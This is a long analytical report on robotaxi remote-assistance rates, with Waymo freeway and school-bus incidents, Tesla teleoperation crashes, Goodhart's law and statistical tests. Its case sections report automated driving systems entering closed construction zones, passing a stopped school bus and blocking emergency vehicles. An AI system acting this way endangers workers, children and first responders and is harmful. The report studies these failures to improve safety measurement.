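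He singled out Tesla's silence as especially concerning because its agents can drive the cars. Tesla's rate of remote driving would also be easier to interpret than a count of requests. Tesla describes direct control as a last resort, so each case should mean that neither the software nor advice from an agent could get the car moving. The rate would still miss cars that field crews recovered, and it would depend on how quickly agents gave up on the alternatives. But it would include few precautionary requests or questions about dirty seats. If it fell steadily on the same roads, without more crew visits, that would be reasonable evidence that Tesla's cars were getting stuck less often.

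## Whether a lower rate shows a safer vehicle

If Tesla's cars got stuck less often, they might still crash as often. Remote help mostly goes to cars that have slowed down, stopped or failed to find an acceptable plan, while many crashes involve a car that had detected no problem a second earlier. To judge whether a lower intervention rate means a fleet is safer, an analyst has to sort difficult scenes by whether the car requested help and whether it needed help, meaning that its own plan would have been wrong.

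### What the rate counts and what it misses

Suppose an invented fleet drives 100,000 miles and meets 100 scenes in which its own plan would be wrong.

| | The car needed help | The car did not need help |
|---|---|---|
| **The car asked** | 90 scenes: an agent can correct the plan | 910 scenes: an agent checks a plan that was already right |
| **The car did not ask** | 10 scenes: the wrong plan goes ahead | All other driving |

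The request rate counts only the 1,000 requests in the top row, or one every 100 miles. It leaves out the most dangerous scenes, the ten in which the car needed help but did not request it. These scenes lower the rate very slightly, because the car adds miles without adding a request.

The operator could reach one request every 200 miles in several ways.

| | Needed help and asked | Asked without needing help | Needed help and did not ask | Miles per request |
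|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 910 | 10 | 100 |
| Fewer precautionary requests | 90 | 410 | 10 | 200 |
| Better driving software | 45 | 455 | 5 | 200 |
| Higher request threshold | 60 | 440 | 40 | 200 |

All three changes produce the same rate, but the number of wrong plans that go ahead ranges from 5 to 40. Not all of those plans would end in a crash, because the car may still brake in time or the road may be empty. In the earlier example of three request policies, the policy with the lowest rate also did not have the fewest errors.

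A lower rate does have one direct safety benefit, because agents have fewer chances to answer wrongly and cars make fewer stops that might leave them waiting in a bad place. If agents gave a harmful answer to one question in 500, this fleet would get two harmful answers before the change and one afterwards, whichever method the operator used. Avoiding one harmful answer is a small benefit compared with the 30 extra wrong plans from a higher threshold. It would matter more in a fleet that almost never failed to ask for help when it needed it.

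### Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes

The best recent examples of cars that may have needed help but didn't request it come from Waymo's freeway service. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet and updated the software. It resumed freeway service in July, starting in Phoenix.

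On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

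California's DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. The order, which became public on November 17, bars the company from running cars without a human driver on any California freeway, for testing or paid rides. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the November incidents came after corrective action and despite an earlier restriction.

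Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets, but it still serves surface streets. The California order has no end date, and a DMV spokesperson said it will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies that led to the order (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

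The public statements from the DMV and Waymo do not mention whether any of these cars requested remote help. In its June recall filing, Waymo attributed the earlier incursions to cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. A car that fails to recognize a construction zone has no reason to request help with it. A car that recognizes the zone but gives more priority to avoiding another hazard may rate its plan as acceptable, so it probably wouldn't request help either.

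A car may also request help and receive it too late. At 65 mph a car travels about 95 feet a second, so it covers almost 480 feet if advice takes five seconds and it doesn't slow down. The safety of a freeway request therefore depends on whether the car slows while it waits, and Waymo has not described what its cars do at freeway speeds.

If the cars did not request remote help during these incidents, the incidents made Waymo's request rate look slightly better. Highway Patrol officers used their own vehicles to block the car on Interstate 280, and a count of remote interventions would not include that.

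An older case shows how harmful a confident mistake can be. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines the October 2023 collision in which a Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it. The software had misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. A person who spent a few seconds looking at the scene before the car moved again might have kept it still.

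### The school bus in Austin

In the next case, the car requested remote help and received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, case number HWY26FH007).

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

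The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind the Waymo also passed the bus. In total, six vehicles passed it, and nobody was hurt.

This would count as one answered session in an intervention rate, the same as if the agent had answered correctly. A company that judged its agents mainly on speed might even have rated the session as good. It is unclear whether the car needed help, because what it would have done without an answer is unknown. Before the agent answered, the car had behaved better than the human drivers around it.

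Senator Edward J. Markey's office used the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It asked whether the agent had held a US driver's license, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images, and why the car had followed the agent's advice. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in the United States and the stop arms were still out when the car started moving.

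The third question matters most for safety. Waymo says its ADS can reject an agent's suggestion, and that safeguard probably works well when the suggestion would steer the car into something its sensors can see. Here the car could pass the bus without hitting anything, so a check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake. The ADS had requested help because it could not confidently interpret the lights, so it had little basis for overruling the agent about them.

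The Austin case also came after Waymo thought it had fixed a school-bus problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained why some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again too soon. Waymo had designed the ADS not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behavior, and in some cases the ADS then calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025.

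The recall report does not mention remote assistance. The earlier cars seem to have moved off without remote input, which would make them further cases in which a car needed help but did not request it. In January the car waited, then moved because of a person's answer. A fix that made the software more cautious around buses could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the January incident.

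By late January, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case on March 25. The number of these incidents that involved an agent is not public.

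Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The query will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Incidents could still have become rarer per school day, because the vehicles had driven with the fault for only about two months before the fix, and many more school days came after it.

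Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and handled them better than human drivers. The company also pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Comparing that total with Waymo's two dozen requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. The NTSB's account, released on March 3, 2026, is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

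### An earlier case at a red light

The official record confirms only part of an older story, sometimes cited by commentators, in which an agent's mistake supposedly sent a Waymo car through a red light.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces a report Waymo filed about an incident in San Francisco in January 2024. A Waymo car had stopped at an intersection and began to move forward while the light was still red. It detected a moped crossing its path and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it.

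Waymo did not explain in its report why the car moved, and it did not mention an agent. Brad Templeton, a former consultant on Google's self-driving project, wrote on his blog, Brad Ideas, that a serious Waymo incident had turned out to be a remote assistance operator's mistake. The post drew comments in March 2024, so he may well have meant this incident. Unless Waymo or a regulator confirms the connection, the school bus case is the only one of the two in which an official account documents the agent's error.

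### Tesla's crashes under remote control

All US developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, on a form that has a field for the type of driver or operator. Tesla's three known crashes with a remote operator involved a fence, a construction barricade and a tree stump.

Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in this field for the Houston crash of May 2026. Electrek found that this was the first time the company had done so in 22 incident reports. The copy of the January 2026 report published by Platform Aeronaut lists the operator type as "None", although the narrative describes a teleoperator taking control and driving into the barricade. A search of the data for remote operators would therefore have missed that crash.

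Both reports also list the ADS as engaged. The Platform Aeronaut copy of the Houston report describes a remote assistance operator who was still trying to recover the car when it hit the stump. An analyst who saw only the engagement field would attribute the crash to the software, but would attribute it largely to the operator after reading the narrative.

The two earlier crashes were also unusual because a safety monitor in the car asked for support. In July 2025 the ADS would not move forward, according to Electrek, and in January 2026 the monitor wanted help with navigation. A count of only the requests sent by the ADS would therefore exclude both crashes, even though a person controlling the car remotely crashed it each time.

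Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that Tesla had asked regulators to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information. The January narrative became public only when Tesla dropped that request. EVwire counted 17 Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin up to March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 mph, including two of the three remote-control crashes. All three are among the 22 reports Electrek counted, making up about 14% of them.

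That share is high if remote driving takes up only a tiny part of the cars' time, as Tesla implies by calling it a last resort. A mile under remote control is probably much more likely to end in a reported crash than an ordinary mile. The remote drivers took over where the software had already failed, so the share doesn't show that they were careless. The damage was minor.

### Whether agents stay attentive

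If cars ask for help less often, agents may become less ready to give it. Psychologists have studied similar problems since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

Mackworth's task resembles watching a video feed for trouble. Most remote agents don't have to do this, because the ADS alerts them when it needs an answer. A lower rate per mile doesn't necessarily leave them idle either, because if the operator cuts its staff in proportion, each agent stays about as busy as before.

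When a question nearly always has the same answer, people can miss the cases that need a different one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by asking people to find a tool in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. The miss rate rose to 16% when one in ten images contained a tool, and to 30% when one in a hundred did. The participants had become used to answering that no tool was there.

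An agent who confirms one good plan after another is in a similar position. If the agent handles 60 questions an hour and one plan in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the agent would see a bad plan about once a month. Missing 30% of those plans would be alarming, and the true miss rate could be higher, since bad plans would be much rarer than anything in the experiment.

In a later experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and many of the misses disappeared. This suggests that people had often pressed the key too quickly and knew it. But Wolfe and his colleagues then found that people still tended to miss rare targets in harder searches. A robotaxi operator could take the simple precaution of letting agents withdraw an answer before the car acts on it. The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no in the school-bus case, so it is unclear whether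 a chance to correct the answer would have helped.

These laboratory tests used still images and simple displays, and the participants were not trained remote agents. The tests are fair evidence that people make more mistakes when what they are looking for is rare, but the percentages may not carry over to operations centers.

Given this finding, an operator that lowers the rate by removing precautionary requests should also make its agents better at catching bad plans, because a larger share of the remaining requests will involve one. In the invented fleet, that share rises from 9% (90 of 1,000) to 18% (90 of 500). If the driving software improves but the car keeps sending the same precautionary requests, bad plans become rarer and agents may catch a smaller share of them. An operator can test this by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, as airports do with images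 of weapons.

### Stops in dangerous places

A car that stops to wait for help is safe only if it stops somewhere sensible. In early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. The delay could have led to a death without any collision.

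Such an event could appear in the statistics as one answered session, as an unanswered request, or not at all, depending on what the car sent and what the company counts. In any of these cases, the statistics would not distinguish it from an event in which the car waited harmlessly at the curb.

A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argues that how a car stops should affect how engineers classify its system. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, the system belongs at Level 4. If the car would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the better label. The commentary also proposes adding a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that a company could not call a car safe just because it has stopped.

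This is a sensible demand, though stopping in a lane is sometimes the best choice, for example when a person may be lying under the car. A useful safety measure would record where each car stopped, for how long, and whom it blocked. An operator could reduce this obstruction by improving how its cars choose where to stop, even if the cars asked for help just as often.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

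The strongest evidence about Waymo's safety comes from its crash data. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They used Waymo's reports to NHTSA to compare its crash rate with human benchmarks for similar vehicles, roads and places.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. The biggest difference was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent. The 95% confidence interval was 87% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

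Waymo has since claimed that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, figures that Potter repeats. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road.

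The peer-reviewed comparison calls for caution because Waymo's own researchers made it, using mileage the company supplied. Police records leave out many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate the true human rate. The data also end before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in late 2025, and California's DMV now considers Waymo's cars a hazard on freeways.

A crash comparison also leaves out near misses, so a fleet can have a good average record despite a serious weakness in a rare situation. None of the November incursions on Route 101 or the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so they would not have changed the injury figures. The DMV acted on the risk that a car at speed might hit a construction worker, without having to wait for a collision.

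The comparison also covers the whole service, including any crashes that agents prevented with good advice or caused. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service is safer than human driving on the roads studied. It can't show how safe the software would be alone, or whether fewer requests made the service safer.

### Whether anyone can link requests to crashes

Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen, and the Los Angeles Times found that the company's crashes per mile have fallen too. Without the size and timing of the fall in requests, nobody outside Waymo can check whether the two rates fell together. Better software could have lowered both, or Waymo could have changed its rules for requests while other improvements reduced crashes.

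No public dataset appears to connect remote intervention rates with safety. NHTSA's crash reports leave out ordinary driving and the requests for remote assistance made during it. In 2025 the California DMV proposed that companies applying for a deployment permit submit summaries of their disengagements, immobilizations and hard braking over the previous 12 months, but these would not have included successful remote assistance.

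The rate is hard to interpret partly because crashes can cause requests for remote help as well as result from them. In January 2026, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph hit a child in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the curb. A simple count would show a crash and a remote session close together, even though the session followed the crash.

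A company could study the link between remote help and crashes by recording whether the car had asked for help shortly before each crash and how the agent answered, then collecting the same information for ordinary driving. For example, if each car in a fleet asks for help once every 100 minutes, the 30 seconds after each request make up 0.5% of driving time. If 5% of crashes happened in those intervals, crashes would be about ten times as frequent then as on average.

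Even this would not show that the requests were dangerous, because cars ask for help in difficult places, where crashes are more likely. The company would have to compare similar scenes in which the car did and did not ask, and serious crashes are so rare that this would take an enormous number of miles. It could start with wrong answers and badly placed stops, which are probably more common than crashes and should already be in its logs.

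## How rates and targets change meaning over time

An operator's intervention rates from one year to the next are rarely directly comparable. Over a year, the software changes many times, the cars start driving in new places, and the company may revise its request threshold or counting rules. A fall in the rate can therefore have four causes: the car has improved, the roads or conditions have become easier, the threshold or counting rules have changed, or people have changed their behavior to meet the target. Each cause would show up differently in the company's logs.

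| Cause | What the logs would probably show |
|---|---|
| The car improves | The rate falls on each type of road, starting with a software release, and wrong plans become rarer too |
| The roads or conditions change | The overall rate moves with a new service area or season, but the rate on each type of road stays about the same |
| The threshold or counting rule changes | The rate drops suddenly, often in every city on the same day, and wrong plans do not become rarer |
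| People work to the target | The rate settles just below the target, while time-outs, crew visits or wrong answers increase |

Staff who are trying to meet a target often change the rate through one of the other causes, for instance by keeping cars out of a difficult district. The logs don't record why they did it, so the best sign that they were working to a target is a related measure that gets worse as the rate improves.

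### How easier roads can hide a worse car

Suppose a fleet drives mostly in a city, where its cars send one request every 10 miles, and the rest of the time on freeways, where they send one every 200. A year later the cars send 10% more requests per mile on both types of road, but much more of their driving is on freeways, so the fleet's overall rate of requests per mile can fall.

| | City miles | City requests | Freeway miles | Freeway requests | Miles per request |
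|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 900,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 11.0 |
| A year later | 600,000 | 66,000 | 400,000 | 2,200 | 14.7 |

The fleet average improves by a third even though the cars have become worse everywhere, an example of Simpson's paradox. The agents would not notice any improvement either, because requests per driving hour rise by about 2% if the cars average 12 mph in the city and 60 mph on freeways.

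A target goes out of date in the same way. In the first quarter, a target of 10% fewer requests on both types of road would have been one request every 12.3 miles. With the later mix of roads, the same 10% cut would be one every 17.9 miles. An operator that kept the old target could beat it with a worse car.

Real data on a changing mix come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). The rate was the same in the second quarter. These stops are probably the "stoppage events" that the commission requires companies to report. Waymo (2026) says in a filing that the term means a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's figure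 counts these events, it leaves out every request that ended sooner or that a car sent while still moving, so it covers far less than a request rate would.

Hubbard concludes from the flat rate that remote help grows with miles driven and not with rides given. Two quarters are thin evidence, because a lot changed between them. Waymo's freeway service stopped partway through the second quarter and came back gradually from the end of July. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%. Empty cars don't have to find a place to drop anyone off, so they may need less help per mile, and the flat average could hide a worse rate on trips with passengers. Stops per ride rose by about a fifth, from roughly 3.3 to 4.0 per 100 rides, so an analyst could report no change or a clear deterioration from the same events, depending on whether they divide by miles or rides.

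The flat rate of long stops neither supports nor refutes the forecast in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey that requests per mile would keep falling significantly, since requests could have fallen even though long stops did not.

### What can happen when the rate becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his law to almost any measure that somebody tries to improve. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for, and all four could affect an intervention rate. The examples below are hypothetical, because no public source shows a robotaxi company doing any of these things to meet a target.

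In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A robotaxi developer might test ten software versions for 10,000 miles each and release the one with the fewest requests. If all ten truly send one request every 100 miles, the winner will show about 85 requests on average. Its rate will look 15% lower than it really is, then return to about one request every 100 miles after release. Longer tests shrink this error but never remove it.

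In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Raising the request threshold could have this effect. In the earlier example of three request policies, the first 90% cut in requests reduced errors from 200 to 29. An operator might conclude that fewer requests mean fewer errors and raise the threshold again, but the second 90% cut raised errors to 56. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behavior changes sharply.

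The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Difficult streets cause requests for remote help, so keeping cars off them lowers the rate without making the cars drive any better. This may still be a sensible safety decision, and it is misleading only if the company presents the lower rate as progress in its software.

The adversarial variant requires a second person with different interests. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Suppose a manager offers engineers a bonus for a lower rate, assuming that the counting rule will stay the same. The engineers could earn it by changing the rule to merge all requests within ten minutes into one event, instead of those within five.

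Agents could respond to a target in a similar way. If their employer wanted cars to spend less time under assistance, agents might approve plans after a glance. The share of time under assistance would fall, but the number of answered sessions might rise, because fewer cars would resolve their problem before the agent replied. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so it has some reason to watch for this. According to its letter, an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete remedial training before returning to live work. This is a strong deterrent to careless answers if someone finds the mistakes, but Waymo checks a sample of events for quality and has not said how large the sample is.

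The damage a target does depends on the size of the errors it rewards. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, pursuing the measure becomes less useful but does little harm. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in the goal, the best scores are associated with worse results. A new counting rule can halve an intervention rate overnight, which better software rarely does, so intervention rates may well fit this second case, and the largest reported improvements would then be the least trustworthy.

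### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented example of a rule for requesting remote help that stopped working well comes from December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In its filing to the commission, Waymo reported that its cars began meeting dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. It also reported that it started returning some cars to their depots around 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

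At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to reply. Waymo's cars usually keep driving while they wait for advice, but at a dark signal they don't proceed until they get an answer, so some stood at intersections in heavy traffic. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

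At a commission conference on January 9, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company voluntarily disclosed the number. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops were caused by general congestion rather than dark signals.

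City supervisors held a hearing on March 2. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The authority's summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. Sam Cooper, who represented Waymo, admitted that the company "did not perform well in that regard".

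The accounts differ on the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. A car without a connection couldn't have added to the surge of requests, so lost connections can't explain all the stops.

Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. Waymo's figures give this view some support. If each of the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed had required a 30-second confirmation, 70 agents could have handled the total of about 58 hours' work in less than an hour. The backlog suggests that the requests came very close together, that each took much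 longer than usual, or that few agents were free to take them. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say when it would increase its capacity.

But agents would have had far fewer requests to answer if the cars had not requested confirmation at signals they could already handle. Stanford CIS points to another design problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent who helps each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

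### Whether the rule dated from a smaller fleet

Waymo said that its early confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages but that its fleet had outgrown them.

Waymo doesn't say when it wrote the rule or how large its fleet was then, but state mileage data give an idea of the growth. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records that all companies' driverless passenger services together averaged under 10,000 miles per quarter before December 2022 and passed two million in the three months to May 2024. Hubbard's figures imply that Waymo alone drove about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2025. If Waymo wrote the rule before mid-2024 and the two sources count the same kinds of miles, its driving in the state had grown at least eightfold by the time of the power cut.

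Growth can make such a rule riskier even if the company hires enough agents for ordinary days, because a larger team needs proportionally less spare capacity. In the invented fleet from the earlier staffing calculation, 1,000 cars needed nine agents, whereas 100 cars with the same rule and the same rate per car would need three. If every car sent one 30-second request at the same moment, the small fleet's agents would clear the queue in about 17 minutes and the large fleet's in about 56.

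Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Any comparison of Waymo's request rates before and after these changes would have to account for them, at least for days with power cuts.

It is hard to tell whether Waymo gave up any safety by having its cars ask for remote help less often. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make things safer. He may be right about traffic lights that have lost power, but that depends on how often remote agents had answered that a car should not proceed, and Waymo has not published that figure.

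The changes deal specifically with power cuts. The following summer, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

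### How to detect a change

Waymo's new alert can detect a surge within minutes, but one surge would barely change a quarterly average. Remote assistance stops in California averaged about 1,760 a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the commission's count uses the same definition as Waymo's filing, another evening like December 20 would add only about 1% to the quarter's total.

For slower changes, an operator can calculate the rate separately for each road type and software version, then apply the new rates to the old mix of roads. In the invented example, applying the later rates to the original 900,000 city miles and 100,000 freeway miles gives one request every 10.0 miles, compared with 11.0 before. This removes the apparent improvement and reveals the 10% deterioration.

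Finer categories contain fewer requests each, and an operator needs roughly 800 requests per category in each period to distinguish a 10% change from chance. If every car gets a software update on the same day, the update's effect is also hard to separate from that of the weather or the service area, which may change the same week. Updating half the fleet first avoids this by letting the operator compare updated and non-updated cars over the same period.

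Outsiders can do some of this work with public data. The commission decided in 2024 to require a record of each incident, such as a collision or complaint, because totals had hidden patterns by place and time of day. The required fields include the time, location and vehicle identification number but not the software version, so researchers can compare neighborhoods much more easily than software releases.

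A change in the counting rule is the easiest to handle if the company keeps its raw logs, because it can then count the same month under both rules and publish both results. Suppose merging requests made within ten minutes of each other, instead of five, lowers that month's rate by 8%. If the published rate falls by 20% when the rule changes, the new rule accounts for 8 of those 20 percentage points.

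Replaying a fixed set of recorded scenes removes the effect of differences in roads. Suppose an operator runs each new version through the same 10,000 scenes. The old version requests help in 500 of them and goes ahead with a wrong plan in 20. A new version requests help in 300. If it goes ahead with a wrong plan in 10, it has probably improved. If it does so in 40, the operator has probably just raised the threshold for requesting help, or the software has become overconfident. Requests on the road would fall by the same 40% in either case.

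In replay, other road users don't react to the car, so the scene becomes unrealistic once the new software version takes a different path. Engineers who see the same scenes every month will also tune the software to them, which turns the test set into another target. An operator can hide some scenes from the engineers and add new ones regularly, running the old and new sets side by side for a while to keep the results comparable.

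The Laplace test is a simple check for whether the rate of a repeated event, such as a machine's breakdowns or a car's requests for help, is rising or falling. If a car sends 100 requests over 10,000 miles at a constant rate, the average mileage at which they occur should be close to 5,000, with a standard error of about 289 miles. If the average is 4,400 miles, the requests came earlier than expected, and the rate was probably falling. A constant rate would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

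The test can't tell why. A fuller recurrent-event model estimates the trend and the other influences together:

**λ(m) = λ₀(m) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)**

Here λ(m) is the expected number of requests per mile after m miles, λ₀(m) is the underlying trend, and each x records a condition such as the type of road, the weather or the software version. Each β measures how strongly that condition raises or lowers the rate. If the x's recorded only road type and period, with λ₀ held constant, the invented example would give a factor of 0.05 for freeways and 1.10 for the later quarter. The model would separate the effect of easier roads from the effect of worse software.

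Such models usually assume that requests are independent once these conditions are known. That assumption fails when one van blocks five cars, and it fails badly during a power cut. An analyst who treated the 1,593 stops of December 20 as independent would be far too confident about any trend that included that day. It is safer to group requests that share a cause and to treat the whole power cut as one event.

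## How the performance behind the rate can be validated

An operator can measure its request rate very precisely and still learn little about safety. A fleet that drives a million miles and averages one request every 10 miles sends 100,000 requests. If the requests are independent, the random error in that count is about its square root, 316, so the operator knows the rate to within about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. That margin would be the same if agents answered every request wrongly. A precise measurement, meaning one that would vary little if repeated, is valid only if it also tracks what people want to know.

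California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show that rates can be estimated less precisely for more serious events. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo vehicles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.5% if the stops were independent. He also reports 201 collisions, counting any contact, however minor, which give a rate to within about 14%. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo, which drove 33.3 million miles in the quarter, would have one fatal crash about every nine months, far too few to estimate a rate.

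### How many miles a safety claim needs

A fleet that has had no fatal crashes can still put an upper limit on its fatal crash rate. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is about e^(−rn). An analyst who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. That happens when rn is about 3, so

**upper limit on the rate = 3 / miles driven without a crash.**

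Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that such crashes are rarer than one per 100 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organization RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a required distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This correction is fair but raises the required mileage by only about 9%.

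The test is hard to pass even for a good car. The table shows how many miles a fleet needs if the analyst allows for some fatal crashes, and how often a car with half the human fatal crash rate would pass.

| Fatal crashes allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a car twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 22% |
| 1 | 474 million | 31% |
| 2 | 630 million | 39% |
| 10 | 1.7 billion | 77% |

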